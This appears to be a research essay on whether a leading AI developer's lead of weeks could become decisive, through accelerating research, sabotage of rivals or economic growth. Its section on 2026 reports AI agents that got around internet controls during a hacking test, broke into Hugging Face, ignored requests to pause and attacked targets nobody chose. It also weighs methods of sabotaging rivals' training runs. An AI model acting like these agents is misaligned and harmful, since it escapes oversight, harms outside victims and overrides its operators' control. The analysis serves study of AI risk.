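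The argument gives a much weaker result for a lead of weeks than for a lead of years. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast as during the Industrial Revolution, seven weeks would equal about 1.3 to 13 years of progress at the Industrial Revolution's pace. Equaling 30 years would require a speed-up of more than 200 times. Kokotajlo equated a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years, but his own multipliers give only 5 to 50.

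He found a more serious mistake himself. In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead in discoveries with a lead in clock time. If two developers keep all their discoveries secret, they are like identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them, which represents the lead in discoveries, grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Now suppose that a strong wind, representing published work that every developer can use, provides nine-tenths of both cars' acceleration. The distance then grows only slightly, and the gap in seconds becomes much smaller.

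Suppose a leader has made ten secret discoveries that the follower would need seven weeks to make. If shared knowledge then makes everyone ten times as fast, the follower can make them in about five days. In the earlier formula, the pace has risen tenfold and the lead has fallen to a tenth, so the gap is the same size as before, but the leader has far less time to use its advantage.

Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, and that dominance becomes less likely the more developers share in the progress. But he thought one company could probably still dominate if 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research took place inside it at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. In the comments on the review, one reader argued that theft and leaks would speed up less than research, which would make it easier to keep secrets for long enough to matter. Kokotajlo agreed that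 this helps the leader but was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shortening of the lead. Another reader asked whether power might depend on the lead in discoveries instead of the lead in time, and he accepted that it might. On that view, faster shared progress harms the leader less, provided that it can act on its advantage within days.

### Using the leader's own model to catch up

A follower may not need to repeat the leader's steps. A developer might use its first model to build a second, use the second to build a third, and then sell access to the third. A rival could then use the third model for its own research and try to build a fourth directly, without paying to develop the first two. Unlike in distillation, the follower uses the leader's model as a researcher, so a better model helps it more.

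The follower still has to supply the chips, data and code for training, and access to the third model doesn't reveal how its developer made it. The leader can forbid competitors to use the model for AI research, though such a ban would be hard to enforce because much of the work looks like ordinary programming. The limits on use that hinder distillation would also help, as would selling only a weaker or more specialised version. If AI researchers need a lot of compute, the leader has a further reason to restrict access, because chips serving customers can't be used for its own research. These measures don't help if someone steals the weights.

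The value of buying access to the leader's model depends on how fast models improve. If the leader uses each new model internally for four weeks before selling it, the follower's AI researchers are always four weeks out of date. That delay amounts to about one index point at today's pace and about 12 points at ten times the pace. Buying access is therefore an excellent way to keep up while progress is slow but a poor one during an intelligence explosion, when the leader also has the most to gain from selling nothing.

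### Evidence of acceleration in 2026

AI already does much of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff used chatbots for short pieces of code between 2023 and 2025, then turned to agents that could write and edit entire files on their own. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that the lines of code merged per engineer per day at the company rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

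AI progress as a whole has not sped up nearly as much. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration. Even a doubling would have raised the value of a seven-week lead from about 2 index points to about 4. More code does not necessarily lead to more discoveries, and researchers may misjudge how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from technical workers that AI had made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive, and a figure of about 4 from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. They find these numbers hard to interpret, although the upward trend is clear.

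Cunningham and colleagues also examined whether the feedback is strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating without more researchers or chips. They estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms and the total effort going into AI research have each roughly tripled every year, so a given percentage rise in effort seems to produce the same percentage rise in efficiency. One more point on Epoch AI's index takes about 15 per cent more efficiency. Each point must therefore make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive, or the gains will fade. Cunningham and colleagues calculate from companies' reports about their engineers that each point has raised research productivity by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. The feedback is not yet self-sustaining by this measure, but the productivity gain per point has been rising.

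The result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. The economists assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but one of the estimates they list is tenfold. Using that figure and changing nothing else would lower the threshold from 15 to about 7 per cent, below the present 9 per cent. The threshold could also be higher than 15 per cent, because research effort may be growing much faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

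The calculation also implies a lower r than Eth and Davidson's. Its ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth, which is roughly equivalent to their r, is about 1, while they put r between 1 and 4. The figures differ partly because Cunningham and colleagues count experimental compute as research effort, whereas the estimates that Eth and Davidson use count only people. The disagreement over r is therefore partly the disagreement over whether AI researchers can make progress without more chips.

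A real acceleration could also be brief. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute use to zero, training would become only twice as efficient, and progress would then stall until somebody improved the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind. They also warn that AI might become far better at improving algorithms without becoming equally good at work whose results are harder to check. A leader could then be far ahead in programming and mathematics but only slightly ahead in persuasion or military planning.

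Experience with AI agents gives some support to the idea that progress stalls when the easy improvements run out. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the rest to people. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contestants had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further one per cent improvement took a person about 16 hours. Each of the six models could spend up to $10,000, but all made only small contributions. However, they started from a record set in March 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

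None of this excludes a much larger acceleration. Two of the economists wrote in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) that they did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Outsiders might not notice when it began. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder, much as epidemiologists calculate whether an outbreak will spread. In that analysis, progress can be rapid without compounding, and improvements can begin to compound before any acceleration is visible, so steady scores on public tests are weak evidence that compounding has not begun.

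Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects AI progress to accelerate greatly, but not without limit. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, he gave a median guess of four or five years of AI progress in a single year, once AI matches the best human experts at AI research. He expects full automation of that research in about 2030 or 2031. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that software could do so much, because past progress had relied on growing compute and on data from human experts. To produce a jump like the one from GPT-3 to Claude's Mythos models, software would have to make up for a roughly thousandfold difference in training compute. Greenblatt replied that AI research suits AI unusually well, since programs can check many of the results and separate improvements usually add up. He thought that current models could already match mediocre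 researchers, though such researchers contribute little.

At Greenblatt's pace, a seven-week lead would equal 28 to 35 weeks of progress at today's rate, or about 8 to 10 index points. The nearest American rival would then be about as far behind the leader in capability as Chinese developers are now. That gap is a serious disadvantage, but it hasn't let any rival dominate Chinese developers. The same number of points might matter more between systems that both outperform every human expert. A seven-week lead would equal five years of today's progress only if the leader advanced about 37 times as fast as developers do now. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) treats a rapid, software-driven explosion as most likely if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, and forecasts a slower one if automation comes in 2035 or 2045.

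## Could the leader sabotage its rivals' AI projects?

Sabotage could probably delay one rival by days or weeks, and perhaps by a few months if the damage stayed hidden. To dominate, the leader might have to hold back every rival for much longer, and no public evidence shows that any developer could do that. Still, a short delay would matter more if AI progress sped up. Three extra weeks of lead add a little under one index point to the capability gap at today's pace, but would add almost nine at ten times that pace.

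### What each kind of attack would cost a rival

The simplest attack is to interrupt a training run. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so an interruption destroys only the work done since the last copy. Finding the cause and restarting safely may take longer than repeating the lost work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's own AI agents accidentally overloaded an internal service for installing software. The service failed on 4 July 2026, and OpenAI had rebuilt it by 8 July. A rival that caused the same failure would have gained at most four days, since much of OpenAI's other work could continue.

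Corrupting a training run can delay a rival far more, because the victim keeps working on a damaged model. If the corruption starts in week 2 and the victim notices in week 10, it has to return to the copy from week 2 and loses eight weeks, plus the time spent looking for the fault. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, expects that a lasting bug could hold back a project for weeks or months. But a severe fault soon shows up in tests and a very subtle one may do little harm, so the attacker has to find something in between.

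A sabotaged data centre is out of use for days if its operators can restore the software from clean copies, and for months if they have to replace chips or power equipment. The effect on research depends on how much of the rival's compute the site provides. A developer that loses one of four equal sites can still run three-quarters of its experiments, and it may be able to rent more capacity. States have more ways to do physical damage than companies do. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a system of deterrence in which states respond to any bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage.

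Stealing weights does not directly delay the victim, which still has its model. Theft also helps a follower much more than a leader, because the leader already has something better. A leader might steal a rival's model to learn what it can do, and the victim would lose some time investigating the theft and tightening security. In a poll that Dean cites, 21 of 27 participants at a 2024 AI security workshop agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes American frontier research as vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, particularly by China.

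Research ideas are easier to steal than weights because they take up much less space. Dean estimates that a thief could get a useful share of a month's best ideas in about one kilobyte of text, whereas stealing the weights would mean copying around two terabytes a month. He says the difference is about a millionfold, but his figures imply a factor of about two billion.

The leader can also slow its rivals without breaking into anything, for example by hiring away a key team. This could delay a rival by months, because the replacements have to learn the project. But recruitment takes weeks, so a leader with a six-week lead might have to start before it was ahead. Losing the team would also do less damage as AI took over more of the research.

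Buying up a rival's chip supply also works slowly. Suppose a rival's stock of chips normally doubles every year. If the leader buys everything the rival would have received in six weeks, the rival ends up with only about 8 per cent fewer chips than it would have had. The leader would have to buy a full year of deliveries to leave the rival with half the compute it expected.

The damage to a rival from hostile rules could range from nothing to the loss of its whole business. Legislation usually takes months or years, but an emergency order can stop work at once. To get such rules adopted, a leader would need political allies more than a better model. William May, of the risk-management association GARP, says in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Tech Leaders Warn About Superintelligence but Can’t Slow the Race* that there may be "incentives to use standards to slow competitors".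 Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* advises against any new regulatory apparatus likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a small set of companies.

### Sabotage in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a race between two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the US and DeepCent in China. OpenBrain starts three to nine months ahead of other companies, and in mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind. The scenario was Kokotajlo and colleagues' best guess at how events might unfold, although their median dates for such advanced AI were later than 2027.

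In this part of the AI 2027 scenario, theft helps the follower much more than sabotage helps the leader. In February 2027, Chinese spies and hackers steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours. The American president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent in response, but they do no serious immediate damage, partly because China has moved 40 per cent of its AI compute to a site with no outside connections. By August, DeepCent is only two months behind.

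Sabotage becomes more effective later in the year, as the gap between the two companies' hacking abilities widens. Dean, who also worked on the main scenario, measures hacking ability by the length of the tasks an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a top team of five professionals would need. The advantages in the table are ratios of the two companies' task lengths, and the slowdowns are his estimates of how much research speed each side loses to sabotage.

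| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's hacking advantage | Slowdown of DeepCent | Slowdown of OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2.5 times | 2% | 1% |
| April 2027 | 2.4 times | 3% | 2% |
| August 2027 | 4 times | 10% | 3% |
| December 2027 | 50 times | 40% | 5% |

In Dean's table, China slowed OpenBrain's research by 3 per cent in August 2027. But a footnote gives an example for that month in which the research slowed from 27.78 times its normal speed to 25 times, a reduction of 10 per cent. Dean may have confused OpenBrain's slowdown with DeepCent's, which is 10 per cent in the same month.

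Even the 40 per cent slowdown explains only part of OpenBrain's final advantage. In December 2027, OpenBrain's AI speeds up research 1,000-fold and DeepCent's speeds it up 200-fold. Dean's percentages imply that these figures would have been about 1,050 and 330 if neither side had sabotaged the other. OpenBrain would still have been more than three times as fast, instead of five times.

Dean's estimates rest partly on a poll of about ten people at a security forecasting session in January 2025. He asked how much better American AI would have to be at hacking for sabotage to add at least one month to the American lead within three months. The answer was about 23 times better. The poll was small, but it suggests that security specialists did not expect a slight edge to be enough.

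Under the earlier conversion from task length to index points, a 23-fold advantage equals almost 23 points. At ten times today's pace, a seven-week lead is worth about 20 points, so progress would have to speed up more than tenfold for the leader to reach the poll's threshold. The comparison is rough because the conversion concerns tasks in general, and a model can be unusually good at hacking. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), an unpublished Anthropic post described Claude Mythos as far ahead of every other model at hacking, although OpenAI matched one of its main results within weeks.

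OpenBrain's American rivals face a political threat. In July 2027 their models are close to what OpenBrain had in January. They lobby for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but the president already supports the company. A month later, the White House prepares a plan to take the rivals' data centres and give them to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute would rise from 20 to 50 per cent. This would set its domestic rivals back further than any cyberattack in the scenario, and it would require the president's cooperation rather than a superior hacking model.

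AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes the same law being used against the leader. In this version, two American companies only one month behind OpenBrain merge after a leaked memo reveals that OpenBrain's strongest model may be misaligned. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to the merged company, whose model looks more trustworthy. The shorter lead doesn't fully explain this outcome, because OpenBrain's model also behaves differently from the one in *AI 2027* and secretly helps Chinese hackers steal it. But a government can more easily drop a leader when another company can take its place.

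### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's investigation, published the following month, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR and Redwood Research examined only events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

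No human directed the attack. The agents were taking a hacking test under reduced safeguards, and no OpenAI model had yet solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then looked for help in other companies' systems. OpenAI reports that most of these agents already had the correct answer but kept going because they had misjudged how the test would score it. The break-in did not improve their scores. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things".

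The attack moved quickly. OpenAI's timeline shows agents finding exposed login credentials on 10 July, running commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and gaining wide access to several groups of servers on 12 July. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the models did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks. The attack can have spanned days and still taken only hours of work if most of that work happened in short bursts.

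OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and four days after Hugging Face announced a security incident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Axios (2026) reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had also missed several earlier warning signs. For a developer with a six-week lead, a nine-day delay would use up about a fifth of it.

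The agents' activity inside OpenAI is closer to what a saboteur of AI research would need. On 19 July they gained full administrator access to a group of computers that supported the company's research. OpenAI was running the agents on its own infrastructure, which gave them an advantage that an outside attacker would lack. The company delayed its frontier training runs as part of its response, so it lost research time even though the agents had not set out to slow it down.

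Anthropic's models also breached outside organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set up the tests incorrectly and that the breaches dated back to April. A malicious software package from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

AISI later measured how often a model would attack a target that nobody had asked it to attack. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. The model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or services they get from others, in 29.2 per cent of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Supply-chain attacks matter for sabotage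 because competing developers often depend on the same suppliers.

Nobody ordered any of these attacks against a competitor. The attacks show that current models can find unknown flaws and combine them into a serious break-in, but a saboteur would have to reach a particular, well-guarded target and damage its research for a long time. The Hugging Face agents used whatever openings they found, including credentials left exposed on the internet. They also got in one another's way, and some ignored requests to pause. People who planned an attack could organise it better and choose its timing, so the incidents may understate what a determined developer could do.

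Company leaders warn that more powerful attacks could come soon. In September 2026, Dario Amodei warned that a more capable group of misaligned agents could take over large parts of the internet within 6 to 12 months, according to Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October that current systems could not yet cause the scale of damage that might become possible in the coming years, though he thought major incidents could come as early as 2027. Damage across the internet might not delay an AI developer for long, because its most important machines may be among the best protected.

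### Delaying every rival for long enough

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the leader is six weeks ahead of its nearest rivals and needs 26 weeks to turn superintelligence into a position that no rival can challenge. To reach that position, it would have to use sabotage to delay each of those rivals by 20 weeks.

Suppose the leader faces five such rivals and has an 80 per cent chance of delaying each one for long enough, regardless of what happens with the others. Its chance of delaying all five for long enough is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The table gives the result for other assumptions.

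| Chance of stopping each rival | Chance of stopping both of two | Chance of stopping all five |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 33% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% |
| 96% | 92% | 82% |

The number of rivals that matter could well be smaller than five. A typical Chinese developer, about 30 weeks behind, would arrive too late in this example even if the leader left it alone. The attacks may also not succeed or fail independently. A flaw in software that all the rivals use could let the leader stop them together, which would raise the chance of complete success towards 80 per cent. Or the first attack could alert the other rivals and make the remaining attacks harder.

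A delay of 20 weeks is also long for a rival that has only six weeks of work left. To stretch those six weeks to 26, the leader would have to cut the rival's speed by 77 per cent and keep it there. The 40 per cent slowdown that Dean gives for December 2027 would stretch them to only ten. Gradual interference would not be enough, so the leader would need either to destroy something that takes months to replace or to repeat its attacks faster than the rival can recover.

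Whether sabotage would work depends heavily on how long the leader needs to become dominant. If it needed eight weeks and was already six weeks ahead, it would only have to delay its rivals by two weeks, and a single well-timed interruption might be enough. If dominance required new factories or armies, the leader might have to hold its rivals back for years.

### Defence, discovery and retaliation

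A rival that is six weeks behind at today's pace has a model almost as good as the leader's. It can use that model to watch for intruders and look for flaws in its own systems, which it knows better than an outsider does. It can also disconnect its most important machines from the internet and keep offline copies of its models and code. Isolation slows down researchers as well as attackers, but a short slowdown does much less harm than a ruined training run. Dean tentatively expects that during 2028 the contest between the United States and China will approach a limit that favours defence.

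The leader also risks discovery. When few organisations have a model strong enough to carry out an attack, investigators start with a short list of suspects. AI agents can also leave detailed evidence. OpenAI reconstructed the Hugging Face attack day by day, partly from records of the agents' written reasoning. A leader could delete such records, but every employee who knew about the operation would also have to stay silent.

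Breaking into a competitor's computers is a crime in the United States, and an American developer's executives, offices and data centres are all within reach of the police. The victims could also strike back with their own models. If even one victim delayed the leader by six weeks, the original lead would be gone. Attacking five rivals at once would give five companies a reason to retaliate and ask their governments for help.

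A large capability gap could defeat several of these defences. A much stronger model might find flaws that the defender's model had missed, or plant a fault that went unnoticed until the saved copies contained it too. A rival whose engineers write code with the leader's model would be even more exposed, because that model already works inside the rival's systems. In the *AI 2027* ending where the race continues, OpenBrain's Agent-5 could carry out "untraceable cyberattacks" on China for the military. If victims couldn't tell who had attacked them, they would find it much harder to prosecute or retaliate.

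Courts are also slow, so a leader that expected to be beyond anyone's reach within 26 weeks might not fear a trial that would begin a year later. But a government could send police to a data centre or cut off its electricity within hours, without waiting for a trial. Better hacking alone would not stop that, so the leader would need the government to remain unaware, hesitate or take its side.

Even in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's very large capability lead does not eliminate its last rival, DeepCent. DeepCent is two months behind in August 2027 and only three months behind in November. By early 2028 it has a mildly superhuman AI, and OpenBrain's far stronger system makes a deal with that AI.

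## Could the leader win by economic growth alone?

A lead of weeks is far too short for one developer to outgrow its rivals, because factories and power stations take years to build. Such a lead could still matter if it started a cycle in which the leader bought more compute with its income, used the compute to build better AI, and earned more income from that AI. Such growth needn't break any law, so rivals and governments would have less reason to strike back than after sabotage.

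### RAND's model of two economies

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models a leading and a following economy in a world where AI can do any work people can. Sytsma, an economist at RAND, tracks the gaps between the two economies in AI capability, deployment (how widely they use AI), and compute. Once the initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year roughly as follows.

- Change in the capability gap = a × capability gap + b × deployment gap
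- Change in the deployment gap = c × capability gap + d × deployment gap, minus a penalty if compute runs short
- Change in the compute gap = e × income gap + f × compute gap

The model measures gaps on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal ratios. The numbers d and f are always negative, because imitation and rival investment shrink a lead. The number a can be negative or positive. If it is positive, the leader's better AI speeds up its research by more than imitation helps the follower. A wider capability gap then makes the gap grow faster, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion.

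The other two feedback loops work even when a is negative. In the deployment loop, wide use of AI generates data that improves the AI, which makes it worth using more widely. This loop outweighs imitation when b × c is greater than a × d. If imitation would shrink both gaps by about 20 per cent a year, a × d is 0.04, so it is enough for b and c each to exceed 0.2. At that strength, a 10 per cent gap in deployment adds about 2 percentage points a year to the capability gap. In the reinvestment loop, the leader spends its extra income on compute, uses the compute to deploy more AI, and earns still more.

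Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 combinations of values, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and with investment that responded quickly or slowly to new opportunities. A run counted as extreme dominance if the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years and the gap was still widening. With a tenth of its income, a leader that rich could spend ten times the follower's annual income on hardware each year.

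Between 39 and 62 per cent of the runs crossed the threshold, depending on the head start and the speed of investment. Of these 2,024 runs, 1,942 involved an intelligence explosion. The other 82 crossed it by accumulation alone, 80 through reinvested income and only two through deployment data, because a leader that deploys AI widely soon runs short of compute. With an intelligence explosion, the leader typically took about 10 years, although Sytsma's summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, mentions some runs that took only three. Accumulation alone took about 14.5 years.

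None of the simulated head starts was as short as a few weeks. But the share of runs in which the gap eventually closed stayed near 20 per cent for every head start, which suggests that a shorter head start would mostly delay the result. As a simplified example, suppose the leader starts 5 per cent richer than the follower and the logarithmic gap between their incomes doubles every 18 months. Each doubling squares the ratio of the two incomes, so the leader becomes successively 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 2.2, 4.8 and 23 times as rich as the follower, and passes 100 times after almost ten years. Halving the original lead would delay this growth by only 18 months.

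The example also shows how late a follower might notice the danger. The leader takes seven and a half years to become about five times as rich, but only a little over two more years to become 100 times as rich.

### Early and late responses

Sytsma tested two ways the follower could respond. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains, which slows the leader's research and expansion. In "ecosystem containment", the follower keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchasing. The table gives the share of runs in which the leader no longer reached the hundredfold gap, even though the follower waited to act until the leader was five times as rich.

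| Response at a fivefold gap | With an intelligence explosion | Accumulation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Strong denial stopped about 25 per cent of the intelligence-explosion runs when it began early, roughly double its success rate at a fivefold gap. Its success was limited because it mainly slows deployment and hardware purchases, while the leader's AI keeps improving itself. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, but the accumulation runs only partly support this. At the same fivefold gap, stronger denial raised the success rate in those runs from 30 to 93 per cent, while starting somewhat earlier made little difference. Those percentages rest on only about 80 runs.

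### Why the shares are not probabilities

Sytsma drew most of the values evenly from deliberately wide ranges to see what could happen, without claiming that every value was equally plausible, so the range of 39 to 62 per cent is not an estimate of how likely dominance is. The range for a ran from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five draws in eight had a self-reinforcing capability gap from the start. About 78 per cent of those roughly 2,500 runs crossed the threshold, compared with about 5 per cent of the other 1,500. The 5 per cent figure is therefore the relevant one for a reader who thinks that the spread of ideas will always outpace self-improvement, and the 78 per cent figure is the relevant one for a reader who expects an intelligence explosion.

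The upper limit of 0.50 is partly a guess. Sytsma derived it from Eth and Davidson's work on software progress and assumed that a quarter of the leader's extra speed would stay out of the follower's reach. If only a tenth did, the same calculation would give a limit of about 0.2.

The linear equations also make extreme results more likely. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster the further they fell behind, fewer gaps would keep widening, and those that did would eventually level off at a very large size.

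The model also describes economies rather than companies, and a developer cannot tax citizens or restrict exports as a country or an alliance can. The model leaves out third countries, most trade and any use of force, and it assumes that the AI does what its owners want. A hundredfold income gap would let the leader buy a great many weapons, but Sytsma takes no position on whether the leader could turn its wealth into political or military control.

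### Weeks of lead and years of construction

| | Time |
|---|---|
| Typical time a model leads Epoch AI's index | 7 weeks |
| Shortest head start that Sytsma simulated | 3 months |
| Building a data centre | 1.25 to 5.5 years |
| Building a chip factory | 2.5 to 6.5 years |
| Hundredfold income gap, fastest runs | 3 years |
| Hundredfold income gap by accumulation | about 14.5 years |

Even the quickest chip factory takes more than 18 times as long to build as a typical lead lasts. If the leader's new model earns enough to pay for a factory, the follower will have a similar model long before the factory opens. The leader may order its factory seven weeks before the follower does, but it then gets the factory only seven weeks sooner. It gains a lasting advantage only if it can also order more than the follower, or buy chips and electricity that the follower would otherwise have had.

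A hundredfold gap in income would require the lead to grow from weeks to years. If the leader's economy grows by 40 per cent a year, a follower with a hundredth of its income is almost 14 years behind. The most plausible way for the leader to extend its lead that far is to keep outspending the follower on compute.

AI might speed up construction too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI systems doing research could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and that explosive industrial growth would probably follow. But it also argues that progress would be fastest in fields such as mathematics and computer science, where researchers can work by reasoning or simulation, and slower where experiments are slow or expensive. Even if AI made construction ten times as fast, the quickest chip factory would still take three months to build.

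### Selling the technology or keeping it

The leader has to pay for its compute, most obviously by selling access to its best model. In 2019, Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo debated whether a company could afford not to do this. Christiano argued that companies let others use their inventions because the payments fund further inventions, and that a leader that refuses to sell has less money than its competitors, so it buys less compute and falls behind. If its technology made it far more productive than everyone else, it could grow just by selling its products.

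Kokotajlo answered that this holds only in the long run, since rich backers can cover losses for years, as DeepMind's did. He also doubted that any company could take over the world by selling things, however good they were, because governments would eventually tax or nationalise it and competitors would copy it.

Wei Dai, who also took part, thought that developers would become unable to afford such patience. If AI made the economy grow 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, at least a tenth of all output would probably go into AI research. Even Google could hardly invest on that scale without earning some of it back quickly. Kokotajlo largely agreed. In such a boom, investors rich enough to fund the leading project one year would be relatively poor the next, so a project that sold nothing would lose its lead as its funding fell behind its rivals'.

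Kokotajlo suggested that a government could get round the problem by taxing the booming economy and giving the money to one secretive project. According to *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Christiano accepted that a major power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but he still thought a company could not.

The longer a leader withholds its model, the more revenue it loses. A developer with revenue of $70 billion a year would lose at most about $9 billion by selling nothing for seven weeks, which rich investors could cover. Economic dominance seems to require ten years or more, and the loss over that period would be ruinous. A leader can therefore afford to withhold its model for a quick act of sabotage, but not for long enough to outgrow its rivals.

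Dai proposed a middle course of selling AI services without giving customers any hardware or software they could copy. Google does this with its search engine, and the leading AI developers do much the same when they sell access to a model but keep the weights. This earns the leader money, gives it data from its users, and helps it attract investors and talented staff.

A leader that sells access to its model shares some of the benefit with its customers, who buy access because it is worth more to them than it costs. Those customers may include rival developers and foreign companies. A competitor with a nearly equal model also limits what the leader can charge. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that states may steal the leader's weights. Selling access can make the leader very rich, but the leader probably won't keep its technology exclusive for a decade.

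### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country that leads in AI starts with far more people, land and industry than any company. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether such a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. The most extreme outcome he considers is one country producing more than 99 per cent of the world's output. He calls the work speculative and his conclusions tentative.

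Faster-than-exponential growth is one way this could happen. If two countries both grow by 3 per cent a year, the ratio between their incomes stays the same. But if growth speeds up as technology and the economy advance, the country that is further along grows faster, and the ratio rises. The table shows how much larger the leader's economy would be if the follower took the same path seven weeks later.

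| Time in which the economy doubles | Leader's economy compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.5% larger |
| 1 year | 10% larger |
| 7 weeks | 2 times as large |
| 1 week | 128 times as large |

A lead of weeks produces something like RAND's hundredfold gap only if the whole economy, including its mines and power stations, doubles about once a week. Even then, the follower would close most of the gap once growth slowed. Faster growth makes a short lead permanent only if the leader also stops the follower from growing the same way.

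Seizing unclaimed resources could give the leader a lasting advantage, because it would still own them after the follower had matched its technology. The largest unclaimed resources are in space, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a race for them among the problems that rapid progress could bring. A seven-week lead would be decisive only if the leader could claim nearly everything of value in that time, or if other countries accepted that whoever arrived first could keep everything. A space industry that doubled every year would grow by only about 10 per cent in seven weeks.

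Trade and imitation also hold the leader back. Countries that own the minerals or chip factories it needs can charge for them, and those that buy its products become more productive themselves. In the discussion under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one reader replied that leaks and human spying would stop once AI systems did the research. The reader thought even a small nation could outgrow the world with a large enough head start ("Years definitely, months maybe") in the intelligence explosion, if no one attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo.

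Those are large exceptions, and Forethought leaves military intervention out of its analysis. *Against racing to AGI* expects states to consider sabotage and physical attacks if they fear subjugation by a rival's AI. These states would also have plenty of time to prepare. To go from a quarter of the world's output to 99 per cent, a country would have to increase its output about 300-fold relative to everyone else's. That would take about 25 years at the rate that would turn equality into RAND's hundredfold gap in 20.

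### Income and competition in 2026

In the spring of 2026, the market for AI models seemed to be concentrating. Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money and power?* said that two giants, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominated it and that Meta and xAI were apparently unable to keep up. Cybersecurity could make the two even more dominant, because companies whose attackers use a powerful model need one at least as good for defence. The same might happen in litigation and financial trading. In such contests customers will pay heavily for the best model even if it is only slightly better, so a small lead could be very profitable while it lasts.

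However, no company has taken a clear lead in revenue. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) puts Anthropic's annual revenue run rate above $65 billion by the end of July. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) gives a similar figure for OpenAI two months later. Both figures come from unnamed sources.

Each company's revenue is about 0.07 per cent of a world economy of roughly $100 trillion. If one of them doubled its revenue every year while the rest of the economy stood still, it would need more than nine years to reach half of that total. A reader commenting on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* suggested that an AI with half of world output could probably take over by brute force.

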